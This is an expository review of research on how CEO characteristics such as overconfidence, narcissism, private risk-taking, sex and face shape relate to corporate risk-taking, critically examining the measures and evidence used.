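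A CEO may also delay exercising options to defer the tax bill. Malmendier and Tate answer that a wish to defer personal tax gives a CEO no reason to buy other companies or to tie corporate investment to cash. That is a fair defence of their results, but it doesn't show that every CEO they class as overconfident is overconfident, since some Longholders may have delayed exercise for tax reasons.

Boards can also press a CEO to keep options as a public sign of faith in the company. Malmendier and Tate argue that investors should then welcome a Longholder's acquisitions, but investors reacted negatively. However, a board might wrongly believe that the signal works, or investors might have reacted even worse if the CEO had sold. Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on either possibility.

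The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that these CEOs like risk. Malmendier and Tate reason that a CEO who likes risk would borrow readily, so investment should depend less on the firm's own cash. Investors should also not object to such a CEO's deals, and the CEO would have no special reason to avoid paying in shares or to buy companies in unrelated industries.

Some of these arguments rest on weak results. Longholders were only slightly more likely than others to pay in cash, and the difference was not significant when Malmendier and Tate controlled for other features of the deal. Longholders' preference for deals in unrelated industries over their own was not significant either. The strongest evidence for overconfidence is the market's poor reception of the deals. None of this evidence rules out a taste for risk as the explanation for the findings on volatility and innovation,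 which are what such a taste would produce.

### Misjudged odds and accepted risks

Malmendier and Tate define overconfidence as overestimating how well things will turn out. This differs from risk tolerance, because a risk-tolerant executive may judge the odds correctly and be willing to accept them.

In the earlier example, the share price is $150 and the CEO has two-thirds of his or her wealth in the options. If the share is equally likely to end the year at $200 or $120, each option will then pay either $100 or $20, compared with $50 today. A rough calculation using the level of risk aversion that Malmendier and Tate assume implies that a CEO who knows these odds should exercise now. An equally risk-averse CEO who believed the share had an 80% chance of reaching $200 would hold. So would a CEO who judged the odds correctly but was only a sixth as risk-averse. A researcher who sees only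 that the options were not exercised cannot tell whether the CEO is overconfident or less risk-averse.

Accurate information would change the first CEO's mind but not the second's. A company that wants to restrain an overconfident CEO therefore needs independent forecasts and people with the power to act on them. Malmendier and Tate suggest more active directors and limits on the use of the firm's own cash. Giving the CEO more shares is unlikely to help, because an overconfident CEO already believes the project is good for shareholders. Researchers have used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, to study tighter oversight.

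A risk-tolerant CEO needs limits on the size of the bets, or a pay contract that penalizes losses more heavily. Shareholders with diversified holdings may be content to impose neither.

Other measures reflect CEOs' beliefs more directly. Malmendier and Tate describe work by Otto, who counted how often a company's earnings forecasts proved too high and found that this was correlated with the CEO exercising options late. A taste for risk alone doesn't explain why a CEO would forecast too high, so the correlation supports the overconfidence interpretation, although some CEOs may publish high forecasts to please investors.

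*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared the measure with assessments from four-hour interviews, most of which took place before the candidates became CEOs. Longholders scored lower on general ability and on specific qualities including analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism. Less able CEOs also tied investment more closely to cash, but the Longholder effect remained after Kaplan and colleagues controlled for ability.

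These traits fit what psychologists have found about overconfident people. But only nine of the 67 CEOs in the sample were Longholders, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence. The ratings are also correlated, so the many low scores may amount to one finding about ability. The study doesn't show whether Longholders misjudge odds or like risk.

The option measure may also miss the kind of overconfidence most relevant to disasters, which is being too sure of one's forecasts, even without expecting unusually good results. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers for ranges that should contain the stock market's return 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Such an executive underestimates how far a share price can move, which makes an option look less valuable and gives a reason to exercise it sooner. The measure could therefore fail to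 identify a CEO who dismisses the chance of a catastrophe as overconfident.

### Performance and newer work

Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, pooled earlier studies and found a weak positive relationship between CEO overconfidence and firm performance. The relationship was stronger in some national cultures, including those that are more assertive and less inclined to avoid uncertainty. Their meta-analysis measures average performance, so it can't show whether overconfident CEOs make results more variable. If these CEOs produce both more large successes and more large failures, average performance could improve while risk rises.

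*Three Essays on CEO Behavior and Corporate Performance* (Wei, 2026) reports that overconfident CEOs take more risk and spend more on R&D. The main finding is that they gain more pay when the market lifts their firms and do not lose as much when it falls. The study applies overconfidence to pay and does not test whether exercising options late measures overconfidence.

Companies have been replacing options with restricted stock, and Malmendier and Tate warned in 2015 that if this continued, researchers might no longer be able to infer CEOs' beliefs from when they exercise their options.

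## Narcissism inferred from photographs, pay and signatures

The most common measure of narcissism in CEOs comes from documents that their companies publish. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, used it to score 111 CEOs of US computer hardware and software firms between 1992 and 2004, then looked at what the firms did next. They defined highly narcissistic CEOs as those who have very inflated views of themselves and are preoccupied with having those views reinforced. In this sense, narcissism is a matter of degree rather than a clinical disorder.

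Narcissism differs from overconfidence because it includes a need for reinforcement. A narcissistic CEO wants an audience, and so may prefer a spectacular acquisition to an equally valuable but dull improvement.

Chatterjee and Hambrick ruled out the questionnaire that psychologists normally use, partly because CEOs who answered it would try to look good, according to AMA's *The Chief Egotistical Officer* (2019), an account of the study by the American Management Association. They used five indicators instead:

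- **Photograph.** The annual report earns four points if it shows the CEO alone on more than half a page, three if the CEO is alone in a smaller picture, two if other executives appear too, and one if there is no picture.
- **Press releases.** This is how often the company's releases mention the CEO by name.
- **Pronouns.** This is how often the CEO says "I", "me", "my", "mine" or "myself" in interviews.
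- **Cash pay.** The CEO's salary and bonus, divided by those of the second-highest-paid executive.
- **Non-cash pay.** The same ratio for shares, options and deferred income.

The index is the average of the indicators, each put on the same scale. Chatterjee and Hambrick took the indicators from the second and third years of each CEO's tenure and the outcomes from later years, so the outcomes could not have affected the scores. They therefore included only CEOs who stayed at least four years. The sample leaves out CEOs who left sooner, such as after a big gamble failed in their second year, which probably makes bold CEOs look more successful than they are.

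*It's all about me* reports that CEOs with higher narcissism scores changed their firms' strategies more and made larger and more frequent acquisitions. Their firms' results were more extreme in both directions and fluctuated more from year to year, but were generally no better or worse on average.

A wider spread around the same average can make rare, severe losses much more likely. Suppose, as a made-up example, that firms under both kinds of CEO earn 6% on their assets on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points under modest CEOs and 6 points under narcissistic ones. If results follow a bell curve, firms will lose more than 4% of their assets in about 0.6% of years under modest CEOs and 4.8% under narcissistic ones. A study that measured only average performance would not detect this eightfold difference.

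Chatterjee and Hambrick chose the computer industry partly because its CEOs have a lot of discretion. They suggested that narcissistic CEOs might do harm in more stable industries, but they could not test this with their data.

### Bad results and good press

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, looked at when narcissistic CEOs take risks. They extended the sample to 152 CEOs at 134 hardware and software firms and measured risk-taking as total spending on R&D, capital projects and acquisitions. They expected most CEOs to spend more after a good year and less after a bad one, because success makes people trust their own ability.

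They also measured praise in the media. Two people rated every article evaluating a CEO in leading newspapers and magazines, from −2 (very critical) to +2 (entirely favourable). A separate count covered awards from business publications.

Recent results and praise influenced CEOs' risk-taking in general, but highly narcissistic CEOs responded much less than others to their firms' performance and more to praise. Chatterjee and Hambrick tested the same idea on 131 CEOs who made major acquisitions between 2001 and 2008. They measured risk by the premium each CEO paid over the target's earlier share price.

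If this is right, comparing average risk-taking could miss the most dangerous difference. Suppose an ordinary CEO spends $110 million after a good year and $90 million after a bad one, while a narcissistic CEO spends $100 million after both. Both average $100 million, but the narcissistic CEO spends $10 million more after a bad year, when the firm can least afford it.

The measure of risk is weak because R&D made up 37% of the spending in the main sample, and Bromiley and colleagues found no consistent positive relation between R&D and firm risk. The acquisition premiums partly address this, since a buyer who pays more has more to lose. The result on praise could also arise without the articles having any influence, since a CEO who tells journalists about ambitious plans may get flattering articles one year and carry out the plans the next.

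Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfidence" because, they argue, nobody can call a CEO overconfident about a particular acquisition without knowing its odds of success, even if the average acquisition loses money for shareholders. The same objection applies to Malmendier and Tate's reading of late-exercised options, although investors reacted poorly to those CEOs' deals, which is some evidence that the CEOs had misjudged them.

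### Whether the indicators agree

A good index has to be reliable, meaning that repeated or parallel measurements agree, and valid, meaning that it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

For an index made of several indicators, researchers usually check reliability with Cronbach's alpha. When the indicators are on the same scale, it is:

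*alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of indicators and *r* is the average correlation between them. By convention, an index needs an alpha of at least 0.70 to be usable. In Chatterjee and Hambrick's 2011 sample, the correlations between four indicators ranged from 0.29 to 0.48 and alpha was 0.71. If the average correlation fell to 0.10, alpha would be only 0.31. Chatterjee and Hambrick had dropped pronoun use as an indicator because it was no longer consistent with the others. CEOs' interviews had become more scripted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

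Of 43 studies of CEO narcissism based on company documents, only six reported an acceptable alpha, and these covered 791 of the 14,956 CEOs. The other 37 had unacceptable reliability or gave no evidence of it. Ten of them relied on a single indicator, citing Chatterjee and Hambrick's work as justification. Attempts to rebuild the index in three new samples of CEOs also failed to produce acceptable reliability, even though they followed the original procedures closely.

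The studies with acceptable reliability averaged about 130 CEOs each, compared with about 380 in the rest. So the large studies, which should give the most precise estimates, mostly use a form of the index that nobody has shown to be reliable.

Random noise in an index weakens the correlations it shows:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability*

If narcissism had a true correlation of 0.30 with risk-taking, an index of narcissism with a reliability of 0.71 would correlate with risk-taking at about 0.25, and one with a reliability of 0.31 at about 0.17. A defender of the index could therefore argue that the true effects are larger than the published ones.

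That defence works only if researchers settle on the index before they see the results. The conference version of the 2007 study had a sixth indicator, the length of the CEO's entry in *Who's Who*. Six indicators can form 63 indexes, which gives a researcher many chances to find a correlation by luck. Dropping pronouns because they were inconsistent with the other indicators is legitimate, since it doesn't depend on the outcome. But studies have used five, four, three or one indicators, so their results are hard to compare even if every choice was legitimate.

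### Whether the index measures narcissism

Chatterjee and Hambrick offered two pieces of evidence that their index measures narcissism. They asked securities analysts who specialised in technology to rate the narcissism of 40 of the CEOs, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the index. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.90, so chance cannot explain the agreement. They also found that CEOs who changed firms kept similar scores, while successive CEOs of the same firm did not resemble each other, which makes a firm's house style an unlikely explanation for the photographs.

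The analysts' ratings are not fully independent of the index. Analysts know CEOs largely through press releases, interviews and public pay figures, the same sources the index uses. They also know about a CEO's recent acquisitions, and may call the CEO a narcissist because of them. In a later comparison, experts' ratings of CEOs from video recordings correlated only 0.40 with the index.

A direct comparison with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, psychologists' standard questionnaire, is even less favourable to the index. In an online experiment, 601 adults, most of them American, played the CEO of a large company for three simulated years. They picked a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and their deputy's, and chose the wording of press releases. Then they answered the questionnaire. Their index scores correlated with their answers at 0.26. Among 97 German managing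 directors and CEOs who did a shorter version, the correlation was 0.15 and not statistically significant.

Much of the gap may be due to noise. The three choices were only weakly correlated, with an alpha of 0.17 among the 601 adults. If we take that figure at face value, correcting both the index and the questionnaire for noise would raise their correlation to about 0.66. The index may therefore measure roughly the right trait, but a score based on a few such choices is a poor guide to whether a particular person has it.

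The simulated company's results also affected the scores. After good years, the mostly American group scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than after bad years, while the German executives scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower. If real CEOs behave similarly, part of what researchers call personality is a reaction to the firm's performance. The experiment is limited, though, because participants set their own pay by filling in a form, which real CEOs don't do.

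Relative pay and prominence may also measure power as much as personality. Pay ratios make up half of the 2011 index, as two of its four equally weighted indicators. A CEO who is one standard deviation above average on all four indicators scores 1.0, but so does a CEO with an average photograph and average press coverage whose pay ratios are both two standard deviations above average. The second CEO could be a modest founder whom the board wants to keep. Chatterjee and Hambrick controlled for some sources of power in 2011, including whether the CEO chaired the board and how much of the company the CEO owned, but those controls would not capture power that comes from reputation.

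Selection could produce the same pattern. A board that hires an outside star to transform the company may pay them far more than anyone else and put their full-page portrait in the annual report to reassure investors. If the next firm hired the star for the same reason, their narcissism score would be high there too, so consistent scores between jobs don't rule out selection.

Researchers use signature size partly to avoid these problems, because a pay committee has no say in how a CEO signs. They typically draw a rectangle around the signature in a company document and divide the rectangle's area by the number of letters in the name. They assume that people who think highly of themselves sign in larger writing. People usually settle on a signature long before they become CEOs, so the firm's recent success is unlikely to have caused it. But a designer can enlarge a scanned signature to fill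 a page, and a large signature might reflect only a handwriting habit.

### Different measures, different answers

Cragun, Olsen and Wright, in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, identified five methods of measuring CEO narcissism. Of the 42 articles they reviewed, 23 used the index in its original or a modified form. Their results suggested that scores vary with firm size, which is another reason to doubt that the index measures only personality.

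A newer meta-analysis by Honsová and colleagues pooled 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the relationship between CEO narcissism and firm performance depends strongly on how narcissism is measured. The relationship was often weak or even negative when CEOs described themselves, and small and positive when other people rated them. Proxies such as the index and signature size gave inconsistent results, and the researchers suggest that these proxies may reflect something other than narcissism.

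The disagreement could also come from the samples, since researchers rarely apply several methods to the same CEOs. The CEOs who agree to answer a questionnaire probably run smaller firms than those whose portraits appear in the annual reports of listed companies, and narcissism may have different effects in the two groups. Ratings by other people have their own bias, because a rater who knows the company is thriving may describe its leader as more grandiose and self-assured. A fair test would score the same CEOs by every method and check whether the results still differ.

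In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, Honsová counts signature size and space in annual reports among the unreliable measures, and says the more established index also has weaknesses. She also points out that narcissism takes different forms. A grandiose narcissist might demand a full-page portrait, but a vulnerable one, who is insecure and easily hurt, might not, so the index would miss the vulnerable narcissist.

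These findings concern average performance, so they don't settle the question about risk. But they weaken the evidence on risk, because much of it depends on the same proxies. Only five of the 124 studies were unpublished, so the pooled estimates will tend to be too large if journals prefer clear results.

Findings on other outcomes are also inconsistent. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that links narcissistic CEOs to managerial fraud and another that links them to less corporate misconduct.

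### Board meetings and appointments

CEOs usually need the board's approval for a large acquisition. In *Setting the tone to get their way*, Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues (2024) studied how narcissistic CEOs might get it. They analysed transcripts of board meetings at 88 listed US firms with 197 CEOs over 20 years. They used software to measure how positive or negative the language was when directors discussed risk-taking, and scored the CEOs' narcissism using photographs, press releases and relative pay.

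Boards discussed risk more positively under CEOs with higher narcissism scores, especially when the CEO also chaired the board. Firms whose boards discussed risk more positively also spent more on risky strategies. The Strategic Management Society, which published the study in its journal, explains that a chair can influence the tone quite directly, for example by deciding who speaks and which outside experts to invite.

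Transcripts are much closer to the decision itself than photographs or share prices, and researchers rarely see them. But the researchers had to ask firms for the transcripts, and *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the 88 firms came from a pool of more than 1,900. Companies that keep full records and share them with academics are probably unusual, perhaps because their boards are better run or have less to hide.

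The direction of influence is also uncertain. A board with promising projects will talk about risk cheerfully and spend more, whoever is CEO. It may also pay the CEO generously, which raises the index score. The finding about CEOs who chair the board could mean that narcissists use their position to get their way, but power alone would explain it about as well. It would help to separate the CEO's remarks from those of outside directors, and to check whether the directors' tone changes after the CEO speaks. If directors were already enthusiastic when the discussion began, the CEO can't have persuaded them in that meeting.

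CEOs can also influence a board by helping to choose its members. Research described by INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, found that CEOs who want support for future decisions try to choose directors who resemble them in personality as well as background. A narcissistic CEO may then have directors who also like bold moves and see no need to restrain them.

Junge and colleagues similarly found that more narcissistic CEOs tended to hire more narcissistic executives below them. They developed a measure of narcissism from LinkedIn profiles, which exist for many executives who never appear in an annual report, and applied it to 12,791 executives at 1,582 US corporations. If narcissism does increase risk-taking, such hiring would strengthen the effect and make it harder to attribute to the CEO alone. This would also fit Hambrick and Mason's original view that researchers should study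 the whole top team.

### Banks around the 2008 crisis

The most relevant evidence on severe losses comes from banks. Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019) studied 92 CEOs of US commercial banks from 2006 to 2014 in *CEO narcissism, risk-taking, and resilience*. Before the collapse of September 2008, banks with more narcissistic CEOs followed riskier policies, including investing more in high-risk derivatives and off-balance-sheet items. The relationship was stronger where stock options rewarded risk-taking and weaker where the board included outside directors who knew the business.

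This pattern is more informative than a simple link between narcissism and risk. If the score only picked out banks that were risky anyway, it isn't obvious why the link would be weaker at banks with knowledgeable directors. But selection could still explain the pattern. Owners who want fast growth might hire a flamboyant CEO, grant plenty of options and appoint directors who won't ask difficult questions.

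Buyl and colleagues also changed the index. They left out relative pay because it did not rise with the other indicators at these banks. They kept the photograph and pronouns, and used the length of the CEO's biography and the number of signatures, with fewer signatures counting as more narcissistic. Leaving out pay makes the objection about pay and power less serious for the banks, but it also means that the bankers and software executives were rated for narcissism on rather different measures.

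After the collapse, banks that had been led by more narcissistic CEOs took longer to return to their earlier performance, partly because of their riskier policies. This could be a sign of lasting damage, but measuring recovery against each bank's own past performance may exaggerate it. Suppose one bank earned 1.0% on its assets in 2007 and another earned 1.4% because it held riskier loans. If both earn 1.1% in 2012, the first has recovered by this measure and the second has not, although they are now doing equally well. Comparing each bank with similar banks' current results would avoid this problem.

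The Troubled Asset Relief Program, which injected public capital into banks from 2008, reduced the difference in recovery by letting banks replace some of what they had lost. Tilburg University, where Buyl worked, went further and said the programme had financed the high-risk strategies of narcissistic CEOs. A sample of 92 CEOs in one crisis is limited evidence for that claim, particularly since the programme also supported banks whose CEOs scored low on narcissism.

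The previous evidence on overconfident bank CEOs, from Ho and colleagues, agrees with this result but is not fully independent of it, because both studies cover the run-up to 2008 and may include some of the same banks. A CEO who kept options too long in 2006 may also have had a large photograph in that year's annual report. If so, the two proxies identified the same bankers, and neither study can show whether the bankers' vanity, their optimism or their banks' business model caused the damage.

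## Sex, private risk-taking and face shape

Photographs in annual reports and pay ratios come from companies' own documents, but public records also contain information about CEOs that their companies had no part in, such as the mortgages on their homes and whether they hold a pilot's licence. Taking out a mortgage is a decision much like corporate borrowing, and flying a small plane is at least a choice to accept danger. Researchers have also studied CEOs' sex and face shape, which are not decisions, so they can affect a company's risk only if they are linked to differences in how CEOs behave or how others treat them.

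### Debt at home and at work

Studies of private conduct assume that people act similarly in similar situations, which psychologists call behavioural consistency. A CEO who hates owing money would be expected to take a small mortgage and keep the company's debt low. Other psychologists think behaviour depends mostly on the situation, in which case a mortgage is a poor guide to conduct at work. Finance theory suggests the opposite of consistency, because a CEO with a large mortgage would suffer more from losing the job and might therefore keep the company's debt low as a hedge.

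Cronqvist, Makhija and Yonker (2012), in *Behavioral consistency in corporate finance*, found that firms tend to borrow as their CEOs do. In a 2010 draft, Cronqvist and colleagues report using property records to look up the mortgages of 605 people who led large US companies in 2004. The mortgages ranged from 0 to 100% of the home's price, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and 22% of the CEOs had never borrowed against their home.

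They describe the CEO's choice with a simple model:

*firm's leverage = a × the level best for the firm + (1 − a) × the level the CEO prefers*

Here *a* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the CEO's pay depends more on the firm's value. If *a* is 0.9 and the CEO prefers 60% leverage when the best level is 20%, the firm's leverage will be 24%. A board can limit the distortion by raising *a* or by choosing a CEO who prefers 20%.

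Firms whose CEOs had borrowed the whole price of their home had leverage 7.2 percentage points higher than similar firms whose CEOs had borrowed nothing. An increase of one standard deviation in home borrowing was associated with 2.5 points more leverage, which is substantial because the median firm's debt was 12.6% of the market value of its assets. If we read the model literally, the CEO's own taste for debt has a weight of about 7% in the decision about the firm's leverage. The true weight could be higher, since one mortgage is a noisy measure of how someone feels about debt.

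Industry alone explained 30.0% of the variation in leverage, and adding home borrowing raised this to 31.6%. The increase is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 among firms in the same industry. This is small, but Cronqvist and colleagues also tested a dozen traits from earlier research, including age, military service and professional background, and none explained as much.

The typical CEO had bought the home five years before the year of the firm's debt figure. The link between mortgage and firm debt also held for homes bought before the CEO's appointment, so the company's finances can't have shaped those mortgages. Wealth doesn't seem to explain the link, because the size of the mortgage predicted the firm's leverage but the price of the house didn't.

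However, Cronqvist and colleagues found no robust relationship between executives' home borrowing and their firms' share-price volatility, cash holdings or dividends. Home borrowing therefore seems to measure a person's attitude to debt better than their attitude to risk.

The evidence from 84 changes of CEO is weaker. Firms' leverage fell when the new CEO had borrowed less to buy a home than the old one, but didn't rise significantly when the new CEO had borrowed more. Boards also tended to replace a CEO with someone who had a similar mortgage, so selection probably accounts for part of the main result.

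Cronqvist and colleagues argue that CEOs also impose their own preferences, because the relationship was stronger where governance was weak. Similarly, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How CEOs’ Personal Finances Affect Their Companies’ Financial Decisions* (2018) reports no link between personal and company debt among CEOs without a dual role (normally as chair of the board as well) or among those who had served less than four years. The idea of managerial discretion predicts this pattern. But a link can be significant in one group and insignificant in another even when the two groups barely differ, so the difference needs to be tested directly.

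### CEOs who fly

Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, wanted a non-financial measure of willingness to take risks. According to the University of Oregon's *Risky Business*, they considered speeding tickets, motorcycle riding and skydiving, but no database of skydiving CEOs exists. The US aviation regulator publishes a register of pilots. Private and business flying in small aircraft causes 21.5 deaths per million hours, which Cain and McKeon calculate is more than 30 times the rate for driving.

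Researchers identified 179 pilots among 3,110 CEOs of large US firms between 1992 and 2009. Most of the pilots lived near big cities with commercial airports, and half weren't qualified to fly in poor visibility, so they probably flew for pleasure.

Annual share-price volatility was 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher at firms run by pilots, compared with an average of 38.8%. Leverage was about 2.5 points higher, and the odds of completing an acquisition in a given year were about a third higher. The volatility result was strongest when Cain and McKeon compared different CEOs of the same firm, but they acknowledge that few firms switched between a pilot and a non-pilot CEO.

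Acquisitions seem to be one source of the extra risk. Firms run by pilots were about 0.9 points more volatile in years when they completed an acquisition, while firms run by other CEOs were about 2.3 points less volatile. The difference is significant only at the 10% level.

Investors did not react badly to the pilots' deals. Where the buyer's share price was low relative to the book value of its assets, they reacted slightly better than to other CEOs' deals, a difference again significant at the 10% level. Malmendier and Tate, by contrast, found that investors reacted poorly to deals by CEOs who held their options too long. The pilots were no more likely than other CEOs to count as overconfident. A licence therefore looks more like a sign of willingness to accept risks than of a tendency to misjudge them, two traits that the option measure can't distinguish.

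A pilot's licence may reflect more than a willingness to take risks. *The Influence of Managerial Risk-Taking and Corporate Leadership on Firm Sustainability* (2025) describes a 2017 study in which Sunder and others treated the licence as a sign of a desire for new experiences and linked it to innovation. Flying is also expensive, and many of the pilots had served in the armed forces, so a licence may partly reflect wealth or military service. Cain and McKeon controlled for military service and found that it had no significant relation to debt or acquisitions. Their result differs from those of both earlier studies of veterans, which also disagreed with each other.

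A pilot's licence is almost useless to an outsider trying to forecast a firm's risk. Pilots led only 6.5% of the firms in a typical year, and volatility varied between firms with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the 3.2-point gap between pilot-led and other firms accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Knowing that a particular CEO flies would shift the best guess for that firm's volatility by 3.2 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

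### Firms run by women

The largest study of CEOs' sex, *CEO gender, corporate risk-taking, and the efficiency of capital allocation* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura, 2016), covers 132,590 firms in 18 European countries from 1999 to 2009. About 95% of the firms were private, and 9.4% were run by women. The study found that firms run by women had less debt, steadier earnings and a better chance of survival.

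They then paired each firm run by a woman with a similar firm run by a man in the same country, industry and year. They also looked at firms where a woman replaced a man, and compared the change in risk with the change at similar firms that men ran throughout.

| Outcome | All firms, women and men | Paired firms, women and men | Extra change when a woman replaced a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 32.4% and 37.9% | 33.1% and 36.2% | −1.7 points |
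| Volatility of return on assets | 2.7 and 5.0 points | 2.6 and 4.1 points | −1.0 point |
| Survival for five years | 61.4% and 50.5% | 66.2% and 56.3% | not measured |

The survival figures are hard to interpret. Nearly half of the firms, most of them sizeable, did not survive by this measure. That is too many for bankruptcy to be the main reason, and takeovers and gaps in the database probably explain many of the cases.

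Changes of CEO are better evidence because the firm stays the same. Volatility fell from 3.6 to 2.5 points when a woman took over and hardly moved at the comparison firms. But boards still chose the new CEOs, and Faccio and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other differences between them and the old ones. When they also paired firms on the CEO's age and wealth, the volatility gap shrank from 1.5 to 0.6 points, though they had this information for only a small part of the sample.

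To deal with selection, the study used a factor expected to make a board more likely to appoint a woman without otherwise affecting the firm's risk. This factor was whether the firm's male directors also sat on the boards of other, riskier firms run by women. With this method, the estimated leverage gap was 7.0 points, larger than the raw gap of 5.5. Fewer than 4,000 of about 224,000 observations involved such directors, so the estimate depends on a small and unusual group.

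Caution also seems to have had a downside. As a firm's growth opportunities improved, investment rose only about half as much under female executives as under male ones. Faccio and colleagues interpret this as less efficient use of capital, though it could also mean that women had more trouble raising money, a possibility the researchers did not test directly.

### Women on boards

Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff (2016), in *Women on board*, studied directors of US firms outside finance from 1996 to 2010. In a simple comparison, firms with more women on the board had less volatile shares. But after allowing for lasting differences between firms and for the possibility that risk affects who joins the board, the researchers found no effect on total risk, market-related risk or firm-specific risk.

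Sila and colleagues give an example of how the simple comparison can mislead. A company that cares about its social reputation may recruit more women as directors and also avoid the disputes and accidents that make shares volatile. Firms with more women directors would then have steadier share prices even if the women had no influence on risk. Risk could also affect who joins the board, if women prefer safer firms. They found some sign of this, but the effect was too small to explain much.

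Their model includes each firm's past risk and uses earlier values of the firm's own data to isolate board changes that current risk could not have caused. They avoided the usual alternative, using male directors' connections to women on other boards, because they found evidence that such connections were related to risk in their data. Faccio and colleagues' method for dealing with selection depends on similar connections, which is a reason to doubt its results for European firms too.

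The two studies don't directly contradict each other. A CEO has far more influence over borrowing than one director among ten, so women could run safer firms as CEOs and make no difference as directors. Faccio and colleagues also compared CEOs of the same firm, which removes the lasting differences between firms that distorted the simple comparison of boards.

Laws requiring more women on boards provide another test because they force many firms to change for the same reason. Sila and colleagues cite a study of Norway's quota that found no change in leverage. Shakeel and Khawaja, in *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, found that leverage and earnings volatility fell after a 2017 law put more women on boards in Pakistan, but firm-specific share-price risk did not change. The 2024 meta-analysis *Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms* notes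 that some published studies link women directors to higher risk, some link them to lower risk, and others find no difference.

### Why population averages may not apply at the top

In the general population, women take fewer risks than men on average. *The Influence of Managerial Risk-Taking and Corporate Leadership on Firm Sustainability* cites a meta-analysis of 150 studies in which men took significantly more risk in 14 of 16 types of activity. The gap varied with age and seemed to be shrinking.

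CEOs and directors are not a random sample of men and women. Suppose, for illustration, that women's tolerance for risk is 0.3 standard deviations lower than men's on average, and that only people more than one standard deviation above the male average reach the top. About 16% of men and 10% of women would qualify. These men would average 1.53 standard deviations above the male average and these women 1.47, so the gap would shrink from 0.3 to less than 0.06. If women had to clear a slightly higher threshold of 1.2, perhaps because they faced more obstacles, those who succeeded would average 1.64 and be more risk-tolerant than the men.

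Something like this may have happened in Sweden, where a study that Sila and colleagues cite found that women directors were more risk-seeking than men. The calculation assumes that people who take risks are more likely to reach the top. If companies promoted people for reasons unrelated to risk, the original gap would remain there.

Age has a similarly uncertain relation to risk. In Cain and McKeon's data, firms run by CEOs aged 40 to 49 had volatility about 6 points lower than firms run by CEOs under 40, but there was little difference between CEOs in their fifties and those in their sixties. Age had no significant relation to leverage or acquisitions. At firms that changed between a male and a female CEO, Faccio and colleagues found that leverage was about 1.7 points higher under a CEO of 60 than under one of 50, and that age had no relation to earnings volatility. The common belief that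 older CEOs are more cautious therefore has some support from share-price volatility but very little from debt. Any effect of age is also hard to separate from differences between generations, a problem that Bertrand and Schoar's study also faced.

### Face shape

In *The face of risk*, Kamiya, Kim and Park (2019) reported that firms whose male CEOs had wider faces had more volatile shares and more debt, and made more acquisitions. They measured the faces of 1,162 CEOs by dividing the distance between the cheekbones by the distance from the upper lip to the brow, a ratio that averaged about 2.0.

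The proposed mechanism is that testosterone widens men's faces during puberty and also makes men more competitive and willing to take risks, which leads them to run riskier firms. In the accepted version of their paper, Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether testosterone during puberty widens the face, and that at least one experiment found no link between testosterone and risk aversion.

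Two assistants who didn't know which company a face belonged to measured each photograph independently, and a third checked any photograph where their measurements differed by more than 5%. Software that located facial features automatically gave similar results.

The estimated effects are small. A CEO three-quarters of the way up the range of facial width ran a firm with volatility about 1 percentage point higher than a CEO one-quarter of the way up. Leverage was 1.05 points higher using the book value of assets and 3.35 points higher using the market value of the shares. Facial width, like a pilot's licence, accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variation in volatility. Facial width had about the same relation to risk among chief financial officers.

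Kamiya and colleagues couldn't compare CEOs of the same firm in their main analysis, because a CEO's face doesn't change and too few firms changed CEO. They examined about 200 changes of CEO separately. In the first year, daily volatility rose by 0.87 points more when the new CEO had a wider face than the old one, or about 14 points on an annual scale. If successors' faces are unrelated to those of their predecessors, the main estimate implies a difference of less than 2 points. The observed difference was about eight times what the main estimate implies, which is a warning sign because estimates from small, noisy samples tend to be statistically significant only when chance has exaggerated them. Over two years, the observed difference was only about 3.6 points.

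The more serious problem is that face shape may not be linked to personality. A study of 137,163 people compared facial width with 55 established psychological scales, covering traits such as impulsiveness, fairness and intelligence, and found no substantial link with any of them. Most earlier studies were small laboratory experiments.

The effect on volatility corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 between facial width and firm risk. If the effect runs entirely through a personality trait, that correlation should roughly equal the correlation between face and trait multiplied by the correlation between trait and firm risk. If the second of these is 0.15, as for mortgages and company debt, facial width would need a correlation of about 0.22 with the trait. A correlation that large would be easy to detect in a sample of 137,163 people, where even 0.02 would stand out clearly from chance.

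People rated themselves on these scales, and impulsiveness is not the same as willingness to take financial risks, so a trait that the questionnaires missed could still link a CEO's face shape to the firm's risk-taking. Otherwise, either boards or investors react to how a CEO looks, or the result is a coincidence. *The Influence of Managerial Risk-Taking and Corporate Leadership on Firm Sustainability* describes a study of 104 US banks that fits either explanation. Banks run by wider-faced men had more volatile share prices, but their accounts showed no sign that they were closer to insolvency.

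### Twenty traits and five outcomes

Chance findings are common when researchers run many tests. Suppose they test 20 traits that have nothing to do with firm risk against five independent outcomes. About five of the 100 tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The probability of at least one such result is 99.4%, and on average between four and five of the 20 traits will appear to predict at least one outcome.

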